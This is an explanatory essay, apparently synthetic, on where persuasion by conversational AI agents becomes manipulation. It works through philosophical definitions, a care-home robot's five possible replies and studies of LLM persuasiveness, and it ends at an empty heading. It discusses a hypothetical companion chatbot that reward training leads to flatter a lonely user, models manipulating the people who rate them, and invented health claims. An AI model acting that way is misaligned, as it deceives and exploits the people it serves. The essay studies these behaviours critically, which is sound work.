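# Persuasion and Manipulation by Conversational AI Agents: Where the Ethical Line Falls, and the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model

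## What are persuasive AI agents, and why is the line hard to draw?

A persuasive AI agent is a computer system that changes what people feel, believe or do by conversing with them. It can be a chatbot, an animated figure on a screen or a robot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, notes that companies already put AI sales agents on their websites. Tens of millions of people use apps that offer an artificial companion. Other agents have aims that few people would object to, such as getting a patient to attend therapy or keeping a student studying. The ethical question is when such influence is acceptable persuasion and when it is manipulation. People have long asked this about salesmen, doctors and politicians, but it is harder to answer for AI agents because of the way they produce their sentences.

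### Agents without a script

Older conversational machines followed a script. A designer wrote the lines and the rules for choosing among them, so stakeholders could read everything the machine could say and remove anything objectionable. Experiments on persuasive robots often used the "Wizard of Oz" method instead, in which a human operator controls the robot remotely, so a person still decided what it said.

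*Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) uses the term generative social agent (GSA) for the newer kind of persuasive agent, a chatbot, avatar or robot that generates its own communicative behaviour towards people. Its core is usually a large language model, a program that developers train on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Given some text, the model computes a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same remark from the same user may get a different answer tomorrow. Because the agent generates its replies during the conversation, a designer cannot approve them in advance.

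A designer can change the material the model works from. The simplest way is to write a system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator places before every conversation, normally out of the user's sight. For example, the operator might instruct the model to act as a friendly assistant in a care home and to leave medical questions to the nurses. Retrieval (in full, retrieval-augmented generation) adds a search step before the model answers, in which other software looks up relevant passages in a database or on the web and inserts them next to the user's question. Fine-tuning alters the model itself. Developers continue its training on more examples, such as a few thousand good conversations between physiotherapists and patients, and this changes the numbers inside the model that determine its output.

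Vonschallen and colleagues distinguish embedded knowledge, which a model absorbs in training (including fine-tuning), from situated knowledge, which the agent receives during use through prompts and retrieved documents. "Knowledge" here means information that shapes the agent's output, and does not imply that the machine understands anything. A care home can read its own system prompt and delete a line, but it cannot do the same with what the model picked up in training about how guilt works on people, because that information is spread across the model. The Knowledge-based Persuasion Model (KPM), which Vonschallen and colleagues propose, rests on the idea that people can control much of the knowledge an agent uses even when they cannot determine its exact output.

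An operator could also filter the model's output and block manipulative sentences before they reach the user, but only if the filter can recognise them. Manipulation was hard to define long before AI, and Bengio and colleagues point out that monitoring for manipulative output runs into this problem.

### Words for influence

Vonschallen and colleagues use a broad definition from psychology, in which persuasion means creating or changing someone's feelings, beliefs or behaviour through communication. The term implies neither approval nor blame, so it applies to a swindler as well as to a doctor explaining a scan.

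Rational persuasion means persuading someone with honest reasons that they can examine and reject. Hardly anyone objects to it. The other terms describe ways of departing from it.

Bengio and colleagues define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal. On the traditional definition of lying, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement she believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. Deception is broader, because someone can deceive without lying. In an example from that entry, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this paltering,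 and it matters for AI agents because checking whether each sentence is true would not catch it.

*Coercion*, by the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what someone does. A threat is a proposal to make a person worse off if she refuses, while an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she agrees. Telling them apart requires a baseline for "worse" and "better", which can be hard to choose. Kiener illustrates this with Robert Nozick's case of a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next day's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. A care home that withheld dessert from residents who skip their exercises would be threatening them, since dessert is included with the room. Giving extra cake to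 those who attend looks more like an offer.

A nudge is a small, deliberate change in how someone presents a choice, meant to steer people towards the better option while leaving the others open. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die of it. The facts are the same, but there is some evidence that more patients agree to the operation when they hear the survival rate. An agent that asks "Shall we go at ten or at half past?" instead of "Would you like to go?" is also nudging. Philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative.

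Manipulation can be provisionally described as influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and that people usually think misuses or bypasses a person's judgement. Bengio and colleagues describe it as influence without the person's full awareness or understanding, and they call the boundary with legitimate influence contentious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains why few people would accept a rule that counts everything between reason and force as manipulation and forbids it. Every influence other than rational argument would then be wrong, including harmless ones such as dressing up for a job interview, which gives the interviewer almost no evidence of what the candidate is like on other days. The rule would also forbid giving a robot a pleasant voice.

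### Five replies to one resident

An 85-year-old woman lives in a care home. A robot comes by in the morning to remind her that physiotherapy starts at ten, and she tells it that she does not feel like going. Assume that the session would do her good, that her mind is clear and that she is free to refuse. The robot might produce any of these replies:

1. An accurate reason. "Today's exercises are for your legs. They help you get out of your chair on your own, and you can stop whenever you like."
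2. Flattery. "But you're the star of the group! Nobody moves as gracefully as you do."
3. An invented medical benefit. "One session like today's halves your risk of a stroke this year."
4. Guilt. "The physiotherapist has set everything up for you. The staff will feel so let down if you don't come."
5. An appeal to what everyone else is doing. "Everybody else on your floor is going this morning." The reply is true, and the agent produced it because her file says that she tends to conform.

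Giving the accurate reason is rational persuasion, while giving the stroke figure is deception. Language models sometimes present false statements as fact, which engineers call hallucination, so a model instructed to encourage attendance could invent a benefit without anyone at the care home or the software company intending to deceive.

The replies that depart from rational persuasion are harder to classify. *The Ethics of Manipulation* describes ten tactics that Irving uses on his acquaintance Tonya after he runs out of reasons to give her. They include charming her, exaggerating the advantages of what he wants, making her feel guilty and convincing her that her friends will disapprove. Each of these replies resembles a tactic on that list. But the entry adds that not everyone will call every such tactic manipulation, and that details matter. Making Tonya feel guilty may be appropriate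 if she plans to do something seriously immoral, but staying in one's armchair is not seriously immoral.

Flattery gives the resident no reason to go. But kind nurses flatter residents routinely, and she may enjoy it while recognizing it as flattery. The guilt reply could be accurate, since the staff may really be disappointed. It resembles a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from a book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A patient is not convinced that he needs a drug, but takes it because his doctor has made it clear that they will be upset if he refuses. The doctor has neither forced him nor persuaded him with reasons. Faden, Beauchamp and King class such in-between cases as manipulation, although much of ordinary family life seems to fit the same description.

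The reply about the other residents is the oddest of the five because nothing in its wording seems suspicious. A neighbour might say the same words just to pass on some news, and the fact is a decent reason to go for a resident who likes company. The reply raises suspicion because of how the agent chose it, which the resident cannot see. Somebody recorded one of her traits, the software placed that record in the agent's prompt, and the agent's reply played on the trait. The case is realistic. In a first test of the KPM, the researchers gave a chat agent based on GPT-4 information about each participant, including how strongly that person tended to conform.

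Any of the five replies may persuade her to go, and if she does, her attendance and the exercise her legs get are the same whichever reply the agent used. The usual measure in this field, persuasion effectiveness, is how far an attempt moves the person's feelings, beliefs or behaviour in the direction the agent argued for. The invented stroke figure may well score higher on that measure than the truth about her legs. A failed attempt doesn't show that a reply was dishonest either, since she may turn down an honest reason. A difference between the replies might emerge later, for instance if her daughter is a nurse and asks where the stroke figure came from, but by then the session is over, and in many cases nobody will ask.

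### How persuasive the agents are

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), the first systematic pooling of the evidence, found that language models were about as persuasive as people. It combined 12 comparisons from 7 studies with 17,422 participants and found no detectable difference between the two, with an average gap of 0.02 standard deviations. Results varied considerably between studies. When Hölbling and colleagues considered the type of model, the topic and the format together, back-and-forth conversation was more persuasive than a single message, but this analysis fits five predictors to twelve data points, and they warn against relying on it.

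The average is also out of date, because the search for studies ended in May 2025 and several of the models were early ones such as GPT-3. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message rather than a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with newer models and 18,978 conversations. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. In the last experiment, which measured real donations to Save the Children, an AI model increased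 giving over a neutral chat by more than three times as much as canvassers from a fundraising firm did.

Much of this advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply and sent them almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the experimenters held the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had trained against it. A robot that speaks aloud to an 85-year-old cannot deliver 300 words a turn, so it may be no more persuasive than a capable nurse. This is a guess, because the experiments paired strangers in text chats, while the resident meets her robot every morning, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective. The AI's effect on opinions also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That is somewhat reassuring in politics, but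 much less so when the aim is to get someone to a session at ten o'clock.

The same experiments suggest that the invented benefit would persuade about as well as the accurate one. Opinions moved more when a persuader made more checkable claims, and this association was about equally strong for accurate and inaccurate claims. The share of false claims in a conversation was also nearly unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The experimenters did not assign true and false claims at random, so these findings are only associations. Still, they suggest that one cannot rely on listeners to tell honest persuasion from deception.

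Researchers usually haven't done this sorting for her either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that earlier experiments did not record how often models use manipulative cues, or whether those cues are associated with changes in people's beliefs and behavior. Most of the evidence on AI persuasion therefore measures how much people's beliefs or behavior changed, but not which kind of reply caused the change.

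## What makes influence manipulative, and can a machine without intentions do it?

Sorting an agent's replies into persuasion and manipulation requires a definition of manipulation. Philosophers have proposed several, and each fits some clear cases and misses others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of how to identify manipulation from the question of whether and why it is wrong. Manipulation may not always be wrong. A carer who tells a fib to lure a confused man away from a hot stove has probably manipulated him, but few people would blame her. Philosophers developed most of these definitions with human manipulators in mind, so it is easiest to start with people and then turn to machines.

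### Getting round reason

A common first thought is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. The clearest example is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where a message to drink Coke flashes by too fast to notice and makes viewers want one without any thought. Real subliminal advertising is almost certainly much weaker, but if it did work this way, almost everyone would readily call it manipulation.

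Ordinary manipulation rarely looks like this. Irving's tactics do not stop Tonya from thinking. If he lets her know that he will sulk, she takes that into account and decides. Read literally, the definition therefore excludes nearly everything that people call manipulation. A looser reading, which counts any influence by non-rational means as manipulation, includes too much. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may tell a smoker nothing new, yet they do not obviously manipulate him. Michael Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that people accept much testimony without deliberating. A traveller who asks a guard for the platform number simply believes the answer. Widening "reason" to include fitting emotions would require saying which emotional appeals are fitting, which is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

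The most promising reply is to drop the idea that manipulation bypasses the victim's reasoning. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator uses the victim's reasoning against her. He intentionally interferes with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. A fraudulent investment scheme needs victims who can work out what a 12% return would be worth to them. On Renzo's account, a manipulator can also get someone to do the right thing, as a care-home robot might. The account's weakness is that "reasons" could mean the reasons she takes herself to have or the ones she really has, and the verdict on a case can depend on which.

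### Trickery and pressure

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it is focused on something that matters less for the person's choice. Philosophers call this the trickery account, and deception is the special case in which the trick concerns a belief. Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, is the standard example. He drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious, and Othello ends up with false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy.

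Defenders of the trickery account disagree about whether a manipulator must know that the reasons he offers are bad. Claudia Mills thinks he must, while Jason Hanna thinks it matters only whether they are in fact bad. A homeopath who sincerely believes in her pills and frightens a patient off antibiotics manipulates him on Hanna's version but not on Mills's. The difference matters for machines because it is unclear whether a language model knows that the reasons it offers are bad.

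Nagging is a problem for both versions. A teenager who asks for a new phone every day for a month deceives nobody, and the parent who gives in may have no faulty belief, since she correctly expects the nagging to continue until she buys the phone. The pressure account fits this case better because it treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Faden, Beauchamp and King use the example of the upset doctor to illustrate such pressure. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver hold that influence becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that one could not reasonably expect any rational person to resist them.

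Iago, however, puts no pressure on Othello. Most philosophers who write about pressure can accept this, because they claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. One could therefore combine the accounts, as Joel Rudinow did in 1978 when he defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The combined definition covers far more cases, but leaves it unclear why people use one word for two such different things. Klenk also has a practical objection. A disclaimer may help against hidden influence but not against nagging, so a designer who has to prevent "manipulation" would still need to ask which kind.

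Noggle has since argued, in a 2025 book, that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. When the manipulator uses pressure, the mistake is akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. The parent who buys the phone at the thirtieth request may know that she shouldn't. But she may instead decide, sensibly, that a quiet house is worth giving in for. The teenager seems to have manipulated her in that case too, and it is hard to say what her mistake was.

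### Hidden influence and carelessness

Concern about digital technology has made another definition popular. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Influence is covert if the person is not conscious of it and could not easily become so. The definition works well for a shopping site that has learned the hour when a customer's resolve is lowest. It also clearly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, since people normally argue and make threats openly.

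The objection is that much manipulation happens in the open. Klenk collects examples in *(Online) Manipulation*. In Anne Barnhill's example, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels. In Moti Gorin's example, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. The other drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, without hiding his aim, until she relapses. Klenk's own example is Zaire, an expert in online advertising who is about to turn thirty. She knows exactly why she keeps seeing ads for baby products, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

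In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue that manipulation probably has to be covert. They say that someone who notices the influence and assents to it has been persuaded, while someone who notices it and does not assent has been coerced. This seems wrong in Janice's case, because her father threatens nothing (he would presumably worry whether or not he said so) and she is free to get on the plane.

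Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, a car buyer who sees through a salesman's appeal to his pride stops it from being manipulation, even though the salesman has done just what he does to everyone else. Policy might then focus on teaching buyers to be alert and leave salesmen alone. Defenders could reply that an attempt to hide the influence is enough. Klenk thinks Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum have ruled out this reply, because they write that manipulators succeed only when the target is unaware. But they may only be distinguishing trying to manipulate someone from succeeding. The salesman would then have tried and failed, and the objection would lose much of its force, though the open guilt trip would still be a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden.

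On Klenk's alternative account, manipulation depends on the manipulator's attitude. Someone acts manipulatively if he tries to get another person to do, think or feel something without caring whether his method shows her any reasons there may be for it. Klenk first called this "carelessness" but, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, switched to "indifference" because "careless" suggested lazy people, whereas manipulators often plan with great care. One of his examples is a political advertisement that shows foreign-looking people because those pictures stir up racial hatred and so make the campaign more effective. The account also explains what trickery and pressure have in common, since Iago and the nagging teenager both want a result and will use whatever gets it.

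Klenk's account seems to cover too much. A father who gets his small son upstairs by shouting "Race you to the bath!" does not care whether the race shows the boy a reason to wash. Klenk accepts that such cases count as manipulation. He uses "manipulative" without implying blame, and suspects that careless influence is often permissible, for instance between parents and young children. The drawback is that calling something manipulative no longer implies that anything is wrong with it.

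His definition also has the odd consequence that a true statement can be manipulative. A salesman who truthfully mentions a car's low mileage is manipulating the customer if he would have said anything that worked. That may well be right, but nobody could tell from the salesman's words that he was being manipulative. Klenk makes a similar point about the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which can be part of a guilt trip or of a harmless conversation. If he is right, any filter that checks only an agent's output will misclassify some of it.

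Some philosophers have concluded that no definition will work. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a matter of degree. An influence counts as more manipulative the more it has of certain features, such as exploiting a weakness, lacking transparency, having effects the person does not want, or departing from what one would expect in the situation. He sees the metaphor of operating a person like a machine behind all these features. Barnhill suggests picking out the feature that made someone suspicious and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem, instead of arguing about the word "manipulation".

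### Verdicts on the five replies

The verdicts below apply these philosophers' definitions to the care-home resident, a case none of them discusses. To set aside machine intentions for now, suppose that a human carer speaks the lines to get her to physiotherapy. The carer has made up the stroke figure and read in the resident's file that she tends to conform.

| Reply | Reason bypassed or subverted | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence | Carelessness |
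|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reason | No | No | No | No | No, if the carer chose it to inform her |
| Flattery | Disputed | Only if the carer wants her to believe it | No | Only if she does not notice it | Yes |
| Invented stroke benefit | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Guilt | Yes, if it distorts her judgement | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | Yes | No | Yes |
| What everyone else is doing | Disputed | Only if she gives it too much weight | Slightly | Yes | Yes |

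The invented benefit is the easiest to condemn, and every account except the pressure account counts it as manipulative. The guilt reply is almost as easy to condemn. She wrongs nobody by staying in her chair, so strong guilt would be out of proportion. The hidden-influence account doesn't count this reply as manipulative, because she can hear what the carer is doing.

Whether flattery is manipulative depends on how both people understand it, which the words alone don't show. If she believes that nobody moves as gracefully as she does, and goes because of it, the carer has tricked her. If they both treat the compliment as a bit of fun, she has no false belief and the carer hides nothing, so the only charge that clearly still applies is carelessness. Since carelessness does not imply blame, playful flattery looks harmless.

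The reply about the other residents is harder to judge. The hidden-influence account seems to best explain why the carer's unseen use of the file is troubling, but it applies only if the trait is a weakness. Suppose the file had said "likes company" instead of "tends to conform". The carer might have used the same sentence, and most people would call that considerate. The others' presence gives someone who likes company a reason to go, but it may only make refusing uncomfortable for someone who conforms. So whether the reply is manipulative depends not just on the use of personal information, but also on whether the trait makes the others' presence a better reason for her to go or makes her less able to resist it. Real people will often have a mix of both kinds of trait.

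Disagreements like these are why Bengio and colleagues call the line contentious in practice. They also expect that measures against manipulation will probably curtail some beneficial educational and emotional uses of AI. For example, a rule strict enough to prohibit every case marked "yes" in the table's carelessness column would also stop a robot from giving friendly compliments.

### Can a good outcome excuse it?

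Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong, all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, the interrogator who must find it. If Irving can get the location by manipulating Tonya, it is hard to believe that he should let the bomb go off.

There are different ways to make room for such cases. On one view, manipulation is always *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is always a moral reason against it, which stronger reasons can outweigh. Irving may then manipulate Tonya, but he ought to use an honest method if he has one that works. On another view, manipulation is only *prima facie* wrong, meaning that the presumption against it lapses in some situations and leaves no moral objection. Marcia Baron combines the two views. Tricking an opponent in a football match is not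 wrong at all, because the presumption does not hold in games. Where it does hold, manipulation is wrong to some extent, although other considerations may justify it.

Cohen disagrees with all of this and denies that manipulation is typically bad. People constantly use non-rational influence to calm a nervous guest or get past an awkward silence, and social life would be much harder without it. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Cohen counts much more as manipulation than most people do. Even under this broader definition, we still need to explain why some manipulation is wrong.

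Harm to the victim cannot fully explain why manipulation is wrong. If it did, manipulating people for their own good would be unobjectionable, and showing that nudges help people would settle the debate about them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses "process harm" for harm that lies in how someone is influenced. It attributes high levels of process harm to all deception, on the ground that deception always circumvents a person's rational decision-making. On this view, the invented stroke figure harms the resident to some degree even if the exercises only benefit her.

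Another common explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's capacity to govern her own life. But manipulation can also support autonomy. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He has helped her do what she chose, yet it would have been better to help her honestly. A defender of the autonomy explanation can reply that Irving reduced her autonomy briefly but increased it overall. Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation reduces autonomy even briefly, since a manipulated person still makes her own choice. She also thinks an autonomous person would not want to be rid of all manipulation, given how much of it goes into courtship. One reply is that false information makes people worse at reaching the goals they have chosen, which is a loss of autonomy in a fairly ordinary sense.

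Mills puts the objection differently, writing that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad one may work as well as a good one. Renzo extends this to manipulation with kind motives, which aims at a person's happiness but doesn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. Renzo's account seems to fit the care home best, because a carer who invents the stroke figure may want only what is good for the resident but has still made the decision for her.

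Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, so there is no wrong special to manipulation. The resident plausibly has a right that her carers not lie to her about her health, so giving her the stroke figure would be wrong on Gibert's view. It is hard to think of a right that friendly flattery infringes.

If manipulation is at least *pro tanto* wrong in the care home, the modest benefit of one physiotherapy session does not seem enough to excuse it, and the carer could give an accurate reason instead. That reason may not persuade the resident, but then she has heard it and declined. More serious consequences would make the case harder. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) lists other factors that change how bad an influence is: how vulnerable the person is, whether she can reverse the action, and how much power the influencer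 has over her. The resident can leave a session halfway through, which counts in the carer's favour, but she also depends on the home for her meals and medicines.

There is an argument for holding AI systems to a stricter standard. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, holds that people should not, for the foreseeable future, approve of AIs that deceive or manipulate someone for their own good. One of his examples is exaggerating the short-term health benefits of exercise. Someone would have to decide which cases are benign, which requires controversial judgements about what is good for people. In effect, the systems would promote the beliefs and values of their developers or regulators. Tarsney adds that where such judgements are not controversial, paternalism is generally unnecessary. This seems doubtful, since someone can agree that exercise is good for her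 and still not feel like doing it. But his worry about developers does not depend on that claim. A carer who fibs affects the people on her corridor, while the developer of a widely used model could affect millions with the same policy.

### A chatbot that nobody told to flatter

Suppose the carer is replaced by a companion chatbot, which a company trains to keep people talking. The chatbot produces varied replies, software scores each conversation by its length, and an automatic procedure makes the kinds of reply found in long conversations more likely. People talk longer with a companion that praises them. After many rounds of training, the chatbot tells a lonely man every evening that his poems are extraordinary. Nobody at the company asked for flattery or has read the conversations.

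The example is close to real cases. Bengio and colleagues cite multiple studies suggesting that products optimised for engagement, such as some AI companions, could foster psychological dependence and reinforce harmful beliefs. They also note that training on human approval may reward a model for manipulating the people who rate it.

If manipulation requires an intention to manipulate, apparently nobody has manipulated the man, but this requirement seems too strong even for people. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she feels neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and it seems right to call this manipulative, although Joan does not consciously intend that effect. Small children also manipulate their parents before they can make complicated plans. Baron therefore thinks it is enough that a person aims to get someone else to do what she wants and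 is reckless about how she does it. Even this weaker condition needs to be adapted for the chatbot, which has no conscious aims that anyone can point to.

### Looking for the intention

One answer is that only people manipulate, and that the chatbot is their tool. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists ways to attribute an intention to an AI system indirectly, based on what its designers intended, what the product is for, what the user intended or what effects were foreseeable. The companion's designers and the business behind it intended long conversations. They did not intend flattery, but they could have foreseen it, at least since researchers began to publish findings like those Bengio and colleagues review. Courts apply the standard of foreseeability in negligence cases, and by that standard the company is responsible for the flattery.

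This answer has the advantage of pointing to someone who can change the system and pay for the damage. It works less well for new tactics. Suppose training had produced a method of keeping people online that no psychologist had described. The company could not have foreseen it, so under this answer nobody would have manipulated anyone, even though the man would have spent his evenings the same way. Klenk warns that such unplanned manipulation, which emerges from a system's automated behaviour, may be a greater threat than people deliberately using AI to manipulate.

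Another answer is to look for something like intention in the system itself. Carroll and colleagues describe AI manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They stress that "intent" in their sense implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and that designers remain responsible for its safety.

A system has an incentive for some behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward in training. To find incentives, researchers can draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and check whether a path from the system's actions to its reward runs through the user's state of mind. In the companion's case it does, because a compliment makes the man feel admired, so he keeps typing and the conversation gets a higher score. A system with an incentive may still not act on it, because training may never produce the behaviour. A model can also learn to flatter without an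 incentive, by imitating the novels and web pages in its training data.

Intent is meant to separate systematic behaviour from accidents. Carroll and colleagues attribute it to a system that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They discuss a test by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, in which an agent intends an action if it performed the action, had alternatives and expected none of them to turn out better. Applying this test requires knowing what the system expects, which is hard to determine for a language model. Another test is whether the behaviour would change if its effects did. The company could retrain the companion on people who leave when complimented, and see whether the flattery disappears. It probably would. But almost any system that learns from rewards would pass this test, so passing it may show only that the incentive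 had an effect, not that the system was planning anything.

It is also unclear whether the chatbot's influence on the man is covert. He can see that it is praising him, but he probably does not know that it does so because praise made earlier conversations longer. Carroll and colleagues admit that they cannot say in general which facts about a system its users must be unaware of for its influence to count as covert.

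They cite the idea that an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. Applying this requires a view of what the man would have done instead. He might have phoned his sister, or he might have watched television alone. Counting all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not, would avoid the problem, but it would also count a program that puts maths exercises in the best order for learning as manipulative, even though the program must influence its pupils to be useful.

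So the companion clearly has an incentive to flatter, while the other features are open to argument. *AI Deception* (2023) uses a simpler test for the related case of deception, asking whether a system shows systematic patterns of behaviour that people would call deceptive in a human. The same test applied to manipulation counts against the companion, because people would readily call a man on a paid telephone line manipulative if he praised lonely callers every night to keep them from hanging up.

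Tarsney objects to definitions that treat a system as if it had intentions. A system may consistently push the people who talk to it in one direction even if its behaviour as a whole doesn't fit any coherent aim. Its effects would be just as dangerous, but a search for its intentions would find nothing.

### Doing without intentions

Klenk's account can apply to a system without intentions if we replace the manipulator's attitude with the function of what the system does. His example is the "watch next video" button on a video site. Its function is to keep people watching, and it would have that function even if no designer had ever thought about it. Similarly, the companion's compliments survived training because they made conversations longer, not because they showed the man reasons to stay. On this reading, the chatbot manipulates him.

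Unfortunately, the same is true of everything else it says. If it correctly tells him when the library opens, that reply also survived training because replies like it kept people talking. Klenk acknowledges the risk that all generative AI will count as manipulative, which would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses. He suggests comparing the system's actual output with what it would have produced if its aim had been to show the user reasons, and treating a difference as a sign of indifference. A reason-giving system would also have stated the library's opening hours, but would probably have said that the poems were uneven. The comparison gives sensible results here, but it seems to depart from Klenk's definition. The salesman who quotes the true mileage only because it works is manipulative by the definition, yet he would pass the comparison. That may be an improvement for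 monitoring an AI system, since its operators have to decide which outputs to stop.

Tarsney defines manipulation by its effect on the user and ignores the system's inner workings. He describes "semi-ideal conditions" for a choice, in which a person has been presented with all the available relevant information and has had enough time to think. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse, under those conditions, for someone in her actual situation. For example, a statement manipulates her if it leads her to choose something she would consider worse under those conditions than what she would have chosen without it. Tarsney uses semi-ideal rather than fully ideal conditions because researchers can give real people the relevant documents and time to read them, but cannot observe what a perfectly rational person would do.

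Deception has a parallel definition in terms of probabilities. Suppose a user thinks a claim is 20% likely and would think it 30% likely under semi-ideal conditions. A statement that moves her estimate to 35% brings her closer to 30%, while one that moves it to 60% or 10% takes her further away and is deceptive. Even a series of true but one-sided reports could deceive her in this way.

For the companion, the test is whether the lonely man would endorse another two hours of chat if he knew how the company had trained the chatbot and had time to think. If he would rather have gone to bed, the flattery manipulated him into staying. Otherwise it did not, although it may still have deceived him about his poems. The same compliments can therefore manipulate some users and not others, which seems plausible.

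The definition gives a stranger result in the care home case. Suppose the resident, fully informed and with time to think, would endorse going to physiotherapy. Then none of the five replies is manipulative, because each moves her towards that choice. The stroke figure is still deceptive. But the guilt reply, if every word of it is true and it leaves her with no false beliefs, is neither deceptive nor manipulative. Tarsney might accept this, since he thinks what matters is whether an AI leads people to beliefs and choices they would endorse on informed reflection. Anyone who agrees with Renzo that one can manipulate a person into doing the right thing will think the definition is missing something. Besides measuring effects, we need at least to ask how the agent chose its words, as Klenk does.

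For now, testing for effects also takes a lot of work. To assess a chatbot in Tarsney's way, researchers would have to compare the choices people make without it, the choices they make after talking to it and the choices they endorse once they are well informed, for many people and many topics. He estimates that this would take at least thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and companies can produce modified versions of a model cheaply. Carroll and colleagues mention an easier method for social media, which is to ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month and take the answer into account. This would also suit the companion, but the company has a reason not to ask because it earns its money from long conversations.

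## What do psychological theories of persuasion say about the difference?

Tarsney's test compares the choices people make with and without a chatbot's influence, but it doesn't examine the thinking that leads to those choices. Social psychologists have studied that thinking for decades, mainly to explain why the same message changes one person's mind and not another's. They distinguished persuasion that relies on careful thought from persuasion that needs very little of it. This can look like the difference between persuading and manipulating, but they did not set out to define manipulation.

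### Two routes to a changed mind

By the late 1970s, psychologists had collected many conflicting results about persuasion. Expert speakers, for instance, persuaded people better than non-experts in some experiments, no better in others, and worse in still others. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, argue that such results depend on how carefully the listener thinks about the issue. They call this thinking "elaboration", and it ranges from none to weighing every argument.

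How much someone elaborates depends on her motivation and her ability. She is more motivated when the issue affects her personally, or if she is someone who enjoys thinking. Distraction reduces her ability, while knowing something about the topic increases it. If she has enough of both, she takes the central route. She examines the arguments and compares them with what she already knows, and her attitude moves in the direction of the thoughts she has as she does so. If she lacks either, she takes the peripheral route, where a simple cue such as the speaker's expertise or good looks can determine her attitude. Without such a cue, her attitude stays roughly the same.

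Petty and Cacioppo compare the central and peripheral routes to persuasion to two students taking an exam. A student who has revised works out each answer from what he knows about the subject. A student who has not revised may also think quite hard, but he relies on what he knows about exams in general, such as that "a" is seldom the right answer. So the peripheral route can involve a fair amount of thought, as long as that thought isn't about the merits of the issue.

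The model predicts that attitudes formed by the central route last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behavior better. A care home that wants a resident to keep exercising therefore has a practical reason to give her arguments. But the central route is demanding, and Petty and Cacioppo note that the peripheral route is a popular strategy when the only available arguments are weak.

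### Shortcuts and careful thought together

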